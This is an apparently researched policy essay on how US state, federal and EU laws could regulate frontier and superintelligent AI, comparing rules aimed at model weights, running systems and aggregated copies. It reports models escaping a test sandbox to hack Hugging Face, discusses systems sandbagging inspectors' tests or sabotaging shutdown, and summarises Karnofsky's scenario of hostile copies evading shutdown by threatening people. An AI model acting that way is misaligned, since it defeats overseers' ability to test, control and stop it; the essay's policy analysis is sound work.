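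The California law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to the EU's definition of an AI system. The word "model" in an American statute may therefore cover more than a file of weights. The law's compute threshold is still based on training, so the broader definition doesn't extend the law to small models with elaborate scaffolds.

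Every frontier developer in California must publish basic facts about each new model when it releases one, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The state's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would have reporting duties but face no civil penalty under the act for neglecting them.

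The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text dropped the cost test and adopted California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

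The three laws differ mostly in the paperwork they require. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contact people. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to requiring a licence. But the state office that receives the statement doesn't judge whether the model is safe, so a company with a superhuman model could file the statement and continue developing and deploying the model.

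Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. In the version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, and whether its internal controls work. Auditors can't determine these things from a model's weights, because they concern the company. They might find that a developer followed every procedure in its framework while training a model far more capable than a person. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

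| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute line | 10^23 for general-purpose models; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Who has the duties | Model providers; providers and users of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
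| Internal use | Partly covered | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Same, on a schedule the state agrees to | Same, on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for model providers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

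### Models that a developer keeps to itself

A developer might use its most capable model for research and never release it. The federal testing bill S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to outsiders, and all three state laws define it in much the same way. But the state laws also regulate internal use. Large developers must review their safeguards before using a frontier model "extensively internally", and must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that the model evades human oversight.

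These summaries are confidential, and the statutes don't require them to include how many copies the developer is running. A developer could mention ten thousand cooperating agents if its framework treated them as a source of risk. If the framework assessed one agent at a time, the summary could be accurate without mentioning the group.

EU law can apply to a developer's internal use of a model by treating it as placing the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market too. An exception is available for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights, but it does not cover systemic-risk models. These rules would seem to apply to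 a laboratory in Paris that runs a powerful model only for its own staff. They probably don't apply to a laboratory in San Francisco doing the same thing, since putting a system into service means supplying or using it in the Union. The exclusion for research and prototyping could also exempt a European laboratory, at least for a while.

### An agent company that rents its model

Suppose a company with forty employees sells an agent that does office work. The agent runs on a model that a large developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the company has added a scaffold and a little fine-tuning.

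In Europe the developer has the model duties under Articles 53 and 55, which include giving the agent company the documentation it needs. The agent company is the provider of an AI system and must tell people they are dealing with an AI when that isn't obvious. If it markets the agent for use in hiring, it will also have the high-risk duties from December 2027. It doesn't have to assess whether its agent could cause a catastrophe. The developer must assess the model for systemic risk, but it may know little about the tools and permissions the agent company has added.

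In the three American states, the agent company has no duties under these laws because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Its revenue doesn't matter, since the $500 million threshold only divides frontier developers into large and small. A bank with revenues of $50 billion could rent the same model and run a million copies without having any duties under these laws. Illinois could be an exception for companies that fine-tune. The senate's text drops California's reference to the computing power that "the person has used", so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who further trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. That reading seems unlikely, given that the law targets the companies at the frontier.

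If the agent then carries out a billion-dollar cyberattack, the developer must report it to the state once it finds out. The agent company, which probably has the logs, may report it as any member of the public can, but doesn't have to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which New York's governor wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The memo doesn't require the other company to report.

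The state laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. If it did, the harm counts, and the duties fall on the developer even if someone else's scaffold made the attack possible. A developer therefore has a reason to control who builds on its model and with what tools, although the statutes let it decide how.

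### Why lawful superintelligence is possible under all four

The fleet of ten thousand copies in the previous section ran on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. None of the three state laws covers that model. The EU would treat it as general-purpose if its owner put it on the market, and would require documentation and a copyright policy. Stricter duties would follow only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. Starting another ten thousand copies would not automatically change the model's legal status.

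These laws largely do not cover governments either. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's law applies to nongovernmental organisations, and all three states exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. A superintelligence ban that borrowed these definitions would still let governments build systems that companies could not.

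The main difference from a ban is that a developer could build a superintelligent model and still comply with the state laws. It would have to publish a framework, assess the model against thresholds it chose itself, and report incidents. If the developer promised in its framework to stop training at some level of capability, the state could fine it for breaking the promise. But the developer could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, presented this approach as deliberate. According to the Daily Herald, he said at the signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards.

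The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider and to demand that it reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. The Commission could in principle keep a superintelligent model off the European market this way if it found a serious systemic risk. The order would apply to the model's provider and cover only availability in Europe, so the developer could keep the weights and continue running copies elsewhere.

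## The case for the trained model as the regulated object

A ban on the weights would close the gap left by European and US state laws. Nobody could lawfully train, hold or run a model above a set threshold, whatever product it was used in.

### Why weights are a convenient target

A trained model's weights are a file, and even a very large model's weights fit on a few ordinary hard drives. An inspector can test the model, record the file's fingerprint (a short number that changes if anyone alters a single weight), and check a year later that the company is still running the same model. This check doesn't work on an agent product, because its makers may change the tools and prompts every week.

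Such a file is also hard to make in secret. Training a model with 10^26 operations in a month would take about 100,000 advanced chips and more than 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly the demand of a small city. The chipmaker, the power company and the owner of the data centre would all know about a customer that size. Few companies can pay for such runs. In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on the most powerful models, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its strictest duties would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

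A ban on weights also applies early. A company needs the weights before it can build an agent, start ten thousand copies or replace its staff, so stopping the training run prevents all of these. Nuclear law similarly controls enriched uranium before anyone builds a bomb. But unlike uranium, weights can be duplicated within hours at almost no cost by anyone who has them, so a government order to destroy forbidden weights will only work if nobody has leaked or published them.

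Under the *FRONTIER Act*, developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a "critical safety incident", and large developers must explain how they protect unpublished weights. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This power is much weaker than a ban, but it shows that a legislature can authorise orders against a model without first deciding which products contain it.

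The most important argument is that every copy inherits the model's knowledge and its skill at each step of a task. Tools, time and more copies can make up for some of what a model lacks. If there is a limit to how much they add, a legislator can set the capability threshold for the model low enough to allow for it, without counting copies or inspecting scaffolds. This approach depends on that limit, because without it no threshold would be low enough.

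### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can calculate in advance how much computing power it plans to use for training. This amount is related to capability because more computing power lets the developer train a larger network on more data. Researchers have repeatedly found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the computing power used to train it increases.

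*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve oversight. Compute correlates with capability and risk and is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Test scores arguably track capability more closely, but they are available only after training and depend on how hard the testers tried.

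The main objection to relying on compute is that it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. A developer might use a large amount of compute to train a model only on protein sequences, or might waste half of it. The paper concludes that compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* similarly recommends using compute to decide which models to examine, and using evaluations and risk assessments to choose safeguards.

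A law that forbade all training above 10^27 operations would go against both papers. A defender of the ban could propose using compute only as a trigger for testing. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and an inspector could test these checkpoints at 10^26 operations, then at two and four times that, and halt the run when the model's ability came close to the banned level. This works only if ability rises gradually between checkpoints and the inspector allows for the further training that developers usually do after the main run, which can add a lot of skill.

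The other response is to accept a crude line because it is enforceable. Although a speed limit stops some drivers who could safely go faster, the police can measure speed but not judgement. I think this is a reasonable defence of a temporary pause. The same defence is harder to accept for a permanent ban with prison sentences, since a defendant could go to jail for training a large model that was not very capable.

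Any fixed compute threshold will also become less accurate over time, because better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years, and a threshold set at today's figure would be nine times too high. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the official in charge must consider better algorithms when reviewing the 10^26 threshold, but can only raise it. That makes sense for a transparency law, because models keep getting bigger and an old threshold would eventually cover ordinary ones. A ban would need the power to lower the threshold, which the annual adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill seems to allow.

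### Weights alone, or a component of a system

A ban also needs to define "model", and the American drafts of 2026 do so differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". A machine-learning process must have calculated those values from training data. This definition excludes the scaffold, the system prompt and the filters.

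The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* defines a model as "a component of an artificial intelligence system" that is derived from mathematical, computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques and that the system uses to produce outputs. The wording has little effect in this bill, which sets up voluntary standards, but the difference between a model and a system would matter in a ban.

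If someone copies a superintelligent model onto a drive and locks it in a safe, the drive contains a model under the House wording. Under the Senate wording, a defence lawyer could argue that it doesn't, because no system is using the file to produce anything. A ban on possession would therefore work better with the House wording.

The Senate wording works better when somebody changes a model's weights by arithmetic. People can combine two related models by averaging their weights, without using any training data. A defendant could argue that the result is not a "model" under the House wording because no machine-learning process calculated the averaged values. A court might well reject this argument, since every number in the average came from training, but the Senate wording avoids the dispute by covering mathematical techniques. However, it might also cover a hand-written formula or a search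 index inside the system, which supporters of a superintelligence ban have no interest in regulating.

The *FRONTIER Act* takes its definition from section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a section that the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend. Congress could therefore change what the *FRONTIER Act* covers by amending a different statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte's and Trahan's draft became 11 separate bills, and that in September the *FRONTIER Act* was still waiting for a hearing in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

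Neither House text has a clear rule for when a model becomes a different one. The June draft adds up the computing power used for the original training and for any later changes the developer makes to "such model". But if a model is a particular set of numbers, fine-tuning replaces it with another model. The *FRONTIER Act* refers instead to changes to "a preceding foundation model", which treats the result as a successor whose total includes the computing power used for the earlier model. This wording suits a ban better because a developer can't reset the count by training in stages.

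Both texts define a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a frontier model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Their examples include publishing the weights and adding a feature. A developer could therefore substantially modify a model without changing its weights. The *FRONTIER Act* would give the new official 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

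### The descendants of a banned model

If inspectors find that a model violates the ban and order its owner to destroy it, the owner and its customers may already have made other versions. The order will achieve very little unless it also covers some of those versions.

Some versions of a model are nearly the same as the original. To run a model on cheaper machines, engineers round its weights to fewer digits or prune it by deleting the weights that matter least. Rounding changes almost every number in the file, and therefore its fingerprint, but the model's answers stay much the same. An order that covered only the exact file would miss these versions.

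Fine-tuning is less predictable. A small amount can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and a large amount can teach it a new field. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that outside developers can typically make bigger changes to fully open models because they have the weights, and that the original developer is less likely to have any control over what they do. The paper also describes companies fine-tuning a model on data the model generated. For example, a developer could have a model attempt each problem a hundred times, use a second model to pick the best answers, and train the first model on them. The improved model might then solve in one attempt problems that used to take many, and the developer could repeat the process.

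A model made by merging two others can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on how the law counts their training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and two companies each use another 3 × 10^25 to train their own versions. Each version has a total of 8 × 10^25, which is under the American threshold of 10^26. Averaging the weights of the two versions produces a model whose total is still 8 × 10^25 if the law follows one line of descent, but 1.1 × 10^26 if it counts all the training that went into the result. The averaging itself uses almost no computing power.

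Distillation is the hardest case, because the new model, known as the student, learns from another model's outputs and need not share any of its weights. Neither a fingerprint nor a compute threshold would reliably catch the student. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, Chinese developers use adversarial distillation as one way to try to overcome their shortage of computing power.

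Distillation is not "model theft," according to the Institute for Law & AI. The distiller doesn't break into the developer's computers or download the weights, and can't see inside the parent model. An order to delete every copy of the parent's weights would therefore not affect the student model.

Congress has several bills on distillation, but they are about foreign competition. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) is about the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities" from closed American models. A bill before Congress since April 2026 calls training that respects the owner's terms a legitimate research method and distinguishes it from "model extraction attacks". The most recent proposal would have a federal standards agency write guidance on such attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The test in these bills is whether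 the model's owner agreed to the distillation. A superintelligence ban would also have to cover distillation with the owner's permission, including a company's distillation of its own model, because permission doesn't make the student model any less capable.

The weights of one model can also be split among several holders. A neural network works through its layers in order, so three companies could each keep a third of the layers and pass the intermediate results to each other. None of them would hold "the set" of weights that the House draft describes. A ban could deal with this by forbidding people to jointly train or run a model, as well as to possess one. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office says the bill would penalize anyone who attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions, which might cover a deliberate split.

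### When a changed model is a new one

A statute could test whether a changed model is new by its lineage, by the compute that went into the change, or by the ability it gained. The European Commission's one-third rule is a compute test. The tests give different answers for the same descendant:

| Change to the model | Lineage | Compute added | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or pruning | Same family | Same model | Same model |
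| Light fine-tuning that removes refusals | Same family | Same model | New only if testers judged the original with its refusals in place |
| Merging two versions | Same family, with two parents | Same model, unless the law adds the parents' totals together | New if it can do more than either parent |
| Distillation | Same family only if learning from outputs counts | A separate model with a small total | No gain over the parent, but a large one for its size |

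Lineage is the most thorough test, but it can cover too much. A tiny program that sorts email would belong to a banned model's family if it had learned from that model's answers. Chatbots also write much of the text on the internet, so most new models have learned something from older models' outputs. The rule would have to be limited to deliberate, large-scale training on outputs. The parent model's owner can sometimes detect this because it takes a great many queries. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Google have both reported or detected such efforts.

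The compute test is easier to apply, but it misses rounding, merging and the removal of safeguards. The capability test is closest to what a ban is meant to prevent, but someone has to examine each of the thousands of versions people make of a popular model and compare it with the original, because a series of small gains could otherwise go unnoticed.

A ban can avoid part of this problem by setting the line at a fixed level of capability. A model over the line is then illegal whether it is new or old, and nobody has to settle its identity first. Identity still matters for deciding whether an approval for one model covers its successor, whether an exemption for released models survives an update, and which files an order to destroy a model covers.

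A rule on derivatives could answer all three. An approval would cover the tested file and any rounded or pruned versions. Any other change would need a new test if it used a lot of compute, added significant ability or removed a safeguard. An order against a banned model would cover everything descended from it, including distilled students, except any that the holder could show was well below the line. Such an order would go further than the emergency orders in the *FRONTIER Act*, which apply only to frontier models. A student distilled with 10^25 operations would not count as one, so the Secretary couldn't use those powers to suspend it. Putting the burden of proof on the holder is easier to justify for a civil order than for a criminal charge, where the prosecution normally has to prove every element.

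Defenders reply that a distilled model usually can't do much that its parent couldn't, so if a ban prevents anyone from training a superintelligent parent, there is nothing superintelligent to distil. That is mostly right, but repeatedly training a model on its own best answers is an exception, because each round can start from a slightly better parent. The compute used to generate and select those answers should therefore count toward total training compute, as it does under the EU's guidelines.

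### The price of a safety margin

The defenders' general answer to tools, fine-tuning and better methods is to set the line well below the level they fear. Suppose legislators believe a superintelligent model would take 10^28 training operations. They allow a factor of 30 for everything people can add after training, a factor of nine for two years of better methods, and a factor of 1.3 for measurement error. These multiply to about 350, so the line should be at roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. The numbers are invented, and the factor of 30 could be far too high or too low, but any reasonable margin lowers the line a lot.

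Companies already sell models trained with more compute than that. A ban with this margin would outlaw some existing products that nobody thinks are superintelligent, and their owners would be the ban's best-funded opponents. Legislators could exempt a model if inspectors tested it with the best tools and scaffolds they could find and confirmed that it fell well short of superintelligence. That would keep the existing products legal, but the inspectors would be testing running systems, so the law would no longer depend only on the weights.

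## The case for the whole running system

A file of model weights can't send an email, move money or order chemicals until a computer runs it, and what it can do then depends on the software, tools, permissions and money that come with it. People who want a ban to apply to the system conclude that inspectors should test the assembled product, because that is what could hurt somebody. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu, a California Democrat, described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions".

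### What tools, memory, permissions and budget add

If an agent that handles a firm's invoices can only read them, the worst it can do is leak them. If the firm also gives it the password to the company bank account, one forged invoice could cost the firm a lot of money. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a test of the model gives the same score.

Memory lets an agent follow a plan for weeks, because it can read what it worked out earlier. A bigger budget buys more attempts, and the operator decides how many to pay for. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

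Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during an internal test that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The instructions and a way out of the test environment therefore both contributed to the breach. But a much weaker model with the same instructions would probably have failed, so the incident supports testing the weights as well as everything around them.

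Under a system rule, legislators also don't need a wide safety margin for tools that people might add later, because inspectors test the system with its tools attached. The law could forbid one dangerous way of using a model while millions of people kept using the same model to summarise documents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, shows what regulating a running system could involve, though it wouldn't ban superintelligence. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems, and the department could order them to use it.

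The bill's definition of an AI system includes any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using AI, so it covers an agent's scaffold. The duties apply to systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Because the threshold is in dollars, a developer can use twice as much computing power before exceeding it if prices fall by half.

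The duties apply to a company that meets three conditions. It must operate such a system or one that incorporates it. It must offer the technology to outsiders, for example as an online service. And it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, including its affiliates' earnings. An agent company with $600 million in sales would probably qualify even if it rented its model, whereas the state laws don't cover companies that haven't trained one. A bank that ran a million copies only for its own staff would not qualify. The department would update the definitions every year.

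Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or "use pattern", and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system's output, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Slowing an agent gives defenders time but leaves its abilities intact. An agent that needs three days at full speed to break into a network would need 30 days at a tenth of that speed. Cutting off its internet access would remove that ability for as long as the block holds.

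A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and the system's operating records so that investigators could work out what happened. That is sensible after an accident, but a ban would also need rules for guarding a suspended system's weights, because anyone who had them could start it again.

The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The department could issue an order once it found that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage would also count. The maximum fine for defying an order would be $20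 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the technology.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that this would work in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The bill's timetable supports his view, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident and the department would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order, while an agent might finish a theft in hours. A ban would depend less on speed if inspectors tested systems before anyone used them. Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. The same concern applies to a ban, since a company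 could build right up to the legal limit.

The bill also has a gap for internal use. It covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Even then, the bill might not apply, because OpenAI was not yet offering the model to outsiders. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security.

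### What inspectors would list and test

A ban on systems would need an inventory and a test before use, and the bill requires neither. The inventory would list the models and their versions, the scaffold, the tools, the memory, the accounts and passwords that the system can use, and the operator's limit on computing power per task. Engineers change scaffolds constantly, so reporting every edit would be unworkable. An operator could log all changes but report only a new kind of tool, a wider permission or a higher computing limit.

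Inspectors would then have to choose a budget for the test. They could test an agent at the highest budget its operator wanted to use, and the certificate would forbid spending more without a new test. Cranes are regulated in a similar way. An inspector tests a crane at its rated load, and the operator may not lift more until it is tested again. Inspectors could also test the agent at $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per task. If the results were still improving quickly at $10,000, the certificate should record that, because the next increase might take the system past the ban's threshold.

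Testing a system on 200 tasks, with five runs of each at $5,000 per run, would cost $5 million. A developer that had spent $100 million on training could afford this, but a start-up that sells an office agent couldn't. The start-up would have to rely on the developer's test and stay within the limits of that test.

### What "easily" could mean

An owner who expected an inspection could disconnect the tools, delete the scaffold, present a harmless model and put everything back the next day. Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill included the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which would close this loophole by extending the ban to the underlying model. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) doesn't mention the phrase when describing the introduced text, but any ban on systems will need something similar.

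The summary doesn't define "easily", and a person who could go to prison for 20 years needs to know what it means. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to follow. Gun law has faced the same problem, because federal law treats a weapon as a firearm if someone could "readily" convert it to fire. A 2022 regulation tells officials to consider factors including the time, expertise, equipment and expense involved.

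A superintelligence ban could use similar factors with numbers attached. For example, a model could count as easily modified if five competent engineers using publicly available software could push it past the ban's threshold within 30 days for less than $1 million. The exact figures are debatable, but the law would have to address each factor.

The budget used to judge whether a model is easy to modify should be a fixed sum, not a share of the model's training cost. One percent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, but one percent of a $10 billion run is $100 million, which very few outsiders could spend. The law also has to specify whether running costs count. A scaffold might cost $2,000 to write and then use $3 million of computing power to produce one superhuman result, so the model would be easy to modify only if running costs were excluded. Including them makes sense for a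 hobbyist, but a large company could easily pay the $3 million, so the limit on its operating budget would have to cover that case.

A time limit is hard to set because engineers now use AI to write software. A job that takes five people 30 days this year might take them three days next year, so a lawful model could become unlawful even if nobody changed it. Certificates should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, and testers should use the best AI assistants on sale at the time.

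How easily someone can modify a model depends partly on their access to it. A customer of an online service can usually add tools but can't change the weights directly, while anyone who downloads the weights can do both. A model could therefore be hard for outsiders to modify until its developer publishes the weights. If the ban also covers the developer's own staff, who always have the weights, testers would need full access in every case.

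The table applies the example test to four changes, with invented costs:

| Change | Money | Time | Skill | Easily modified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a search tool and a memory | $5,000 | 2 days | One programmer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | $20,000 | 1 week | One engineer with some machine-learning experience | Yes |
| A new scaffold, refined over hundreds of trial runs | $900,000 | 4 weeks | Five engineers | Yes, but only just |
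| Further training with a third of the original computing power | $35 million | 4 months | A specialist team | No |

An inspector would hire a team, give it the statutory budget and deadline, and see whether it succeeded. Success would be conclusive, but failure would prove much less, because another team might have a better idea. Tripling the testers' budget would provide some margin for this and make it harder for a developer to pass by hiring a lazy team.

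### The number of possible offenders

Few organisations can train a leading model, but anyone who can program and pay for access to one can build an agent. A ban on systems would therefore apply to a huge number of people, and no agency could inspect them all. The AI Kill Switch Act limits how many people it covers through its revenue threshold and an exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use. A ban couldn't copy that exemption, because a superintelligence in a university would be as dangerous as one in a company.

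Supporters of a system rule can reply that many of these programmers rent their models. The provider can monitor how customers use a model and close accounts, which is one of the abilities the bill would require. If crossing the line takes a lot of computing power, few people will be able to pay for it, and cloud companies will know who they are.

Neither reply works when a model's weights are public and someone can take it over the line on a few machines. There are no accounts to close, so the law has to stop the developer from publishing the weights. The "easily modified" clause could do this, but the system rule would then be a rule about models.

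### Who answers for a stranger's software

Suppose a developer releases a lawful model, and a year later a stranger writes a scaffold that makes it superintelligent. If the model itself then becomes illegal, the developer has broken the law without doing anything new, and every other customer has to stop using it.

A fairer rule would divide responsibility between the model's developer and the assembler, meaning whoever builds the system. The developer would test before release whether the model could be easily modified, publish the tools and budgets it had tested, and cut off customers who exceeded them. An assembler that went beyond those limits, for example by spending ten times the tested budget, would be liable for the result. If the assembler stayed within the limits and the system still crossed the line, the developer's test was inadequate. The developer should then be fined, and prosecuted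 only if it had been reckless.

If an assembler divides its work among fifty accounts to hide the total, the developer should be liable only if it ignored clear signs of this. If somebody publishes a much better scaffold after the developer has tested the model properly, nobody has done anything wrong, but the developer should have to test again, and the regulator could throttle the model until the results come in.

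According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department once the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ended. The department could write this division into the charters. Whether an assembler would need one is less clear, because the bill defines advanced AI by the computing power used in training, and an assembler might not train anything.

The division also affects where a regulator should send an order. Homeland Security could send one under the AI Kill Switch Act to either company if both met the thresholds. Starting with the assembler would normally do less damage, because that order would stop one product, while an order to the developer could interrupt thousands of unrelated ones. But the regulator would need the developer's help to preserve the weights, since a company that rents a model doesn't hold them.

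### More combinations than anyone can test

With 20 tools that an operator can turn on or off, a model has more than a million possible configurations. Testing each one for $1,000 would cost over $1 billion, and that leaves out different prompts, memories and budgets.

Testers could instead begin with the most powerful configuration, giving the agent every tool, every permission and the largest budget at once. An agent with more tools can usually do at least as much as one with fewer, so a pass would cover most of the smaller combinations. But a long list of tools can make a model perform worse, so a second team should also test smaller sets of its own choosing. Nobody can test tools that don't exist yet, which is another reason for certificates to expire.

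A system that hid its abilities would defeat even a thorough test. The AI Kill Switch Act counts concealment as a covered incident only outside structured testing, so a system that deliberately did badly on inspectors' tests would not trigger an emergency order. A ban that relied on tests would have to treat evidence of deliberate underperformance as grounds for suspension.

The certificate would also limit only what one agent could spend on one task. An operator could start a thousand agents, keep each of them within its budget and have them work on the same project. That would break the rule only if the agents counted as one system.

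## The case for counting all copies together

Under an aggregation clause, a regulator would count those thousand agents as one, adding up everything an operator runs before comparing the total with a legal limit. American banks already follow a similar rule. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. If the bank knows that several smaller transactions on the same day belong to one customer, it must add them together.

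The argument for a clause that counts all copies together is that numbers alone could make AI dangerous, even if no single copy were smarter than a person.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks the danger that Bostrom and others saw in an AI far more intelligent than people would remain even without such an AI. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely on a computer can do, and no more, and works out how many copies of it could run.

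He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the model to run about 300 million copies for a year, or more than a billion for 100 days.

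Three hundred million copies would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

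Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies are hostile and cooperate with each other, so the post is only about what they could do. If people tried to switch off the servers, he thinks a large population of copies would probably find a way around this, for example by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for it, or by faking normal work on a company's own machines.

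If he is right, a law based on testing one copy could miss the point at which the system becomes dangerous. The developer could reach that point just by starting more copies on the computers freed when training ended.

### The same sum with current figures

No developer has announced a training run near 10^30 operations, so the table repeats Karnofsky's division for smaller runs. It also shows the results if running a copy takes 10^15 operations per second, the central estimate in Cotra's report, which is ten times Karnofsky's figure.

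| Training run | Copies for a year at 10^14 operations per second | Copies for a year at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 operations (Karnofsky) | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10^27 operations | 317,000 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 operations (the line in the US state laws) | 32,000 | 3,200 |

A run of 10^27 operations would therefore give its developer a workforce the size of a large company's, not a country's. The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each one needs. If a human-level copy had to reason at length about every step and needed 10^17 operations per second, even the compute used in Karnofsky's enormous run could support only 317,000 copies.

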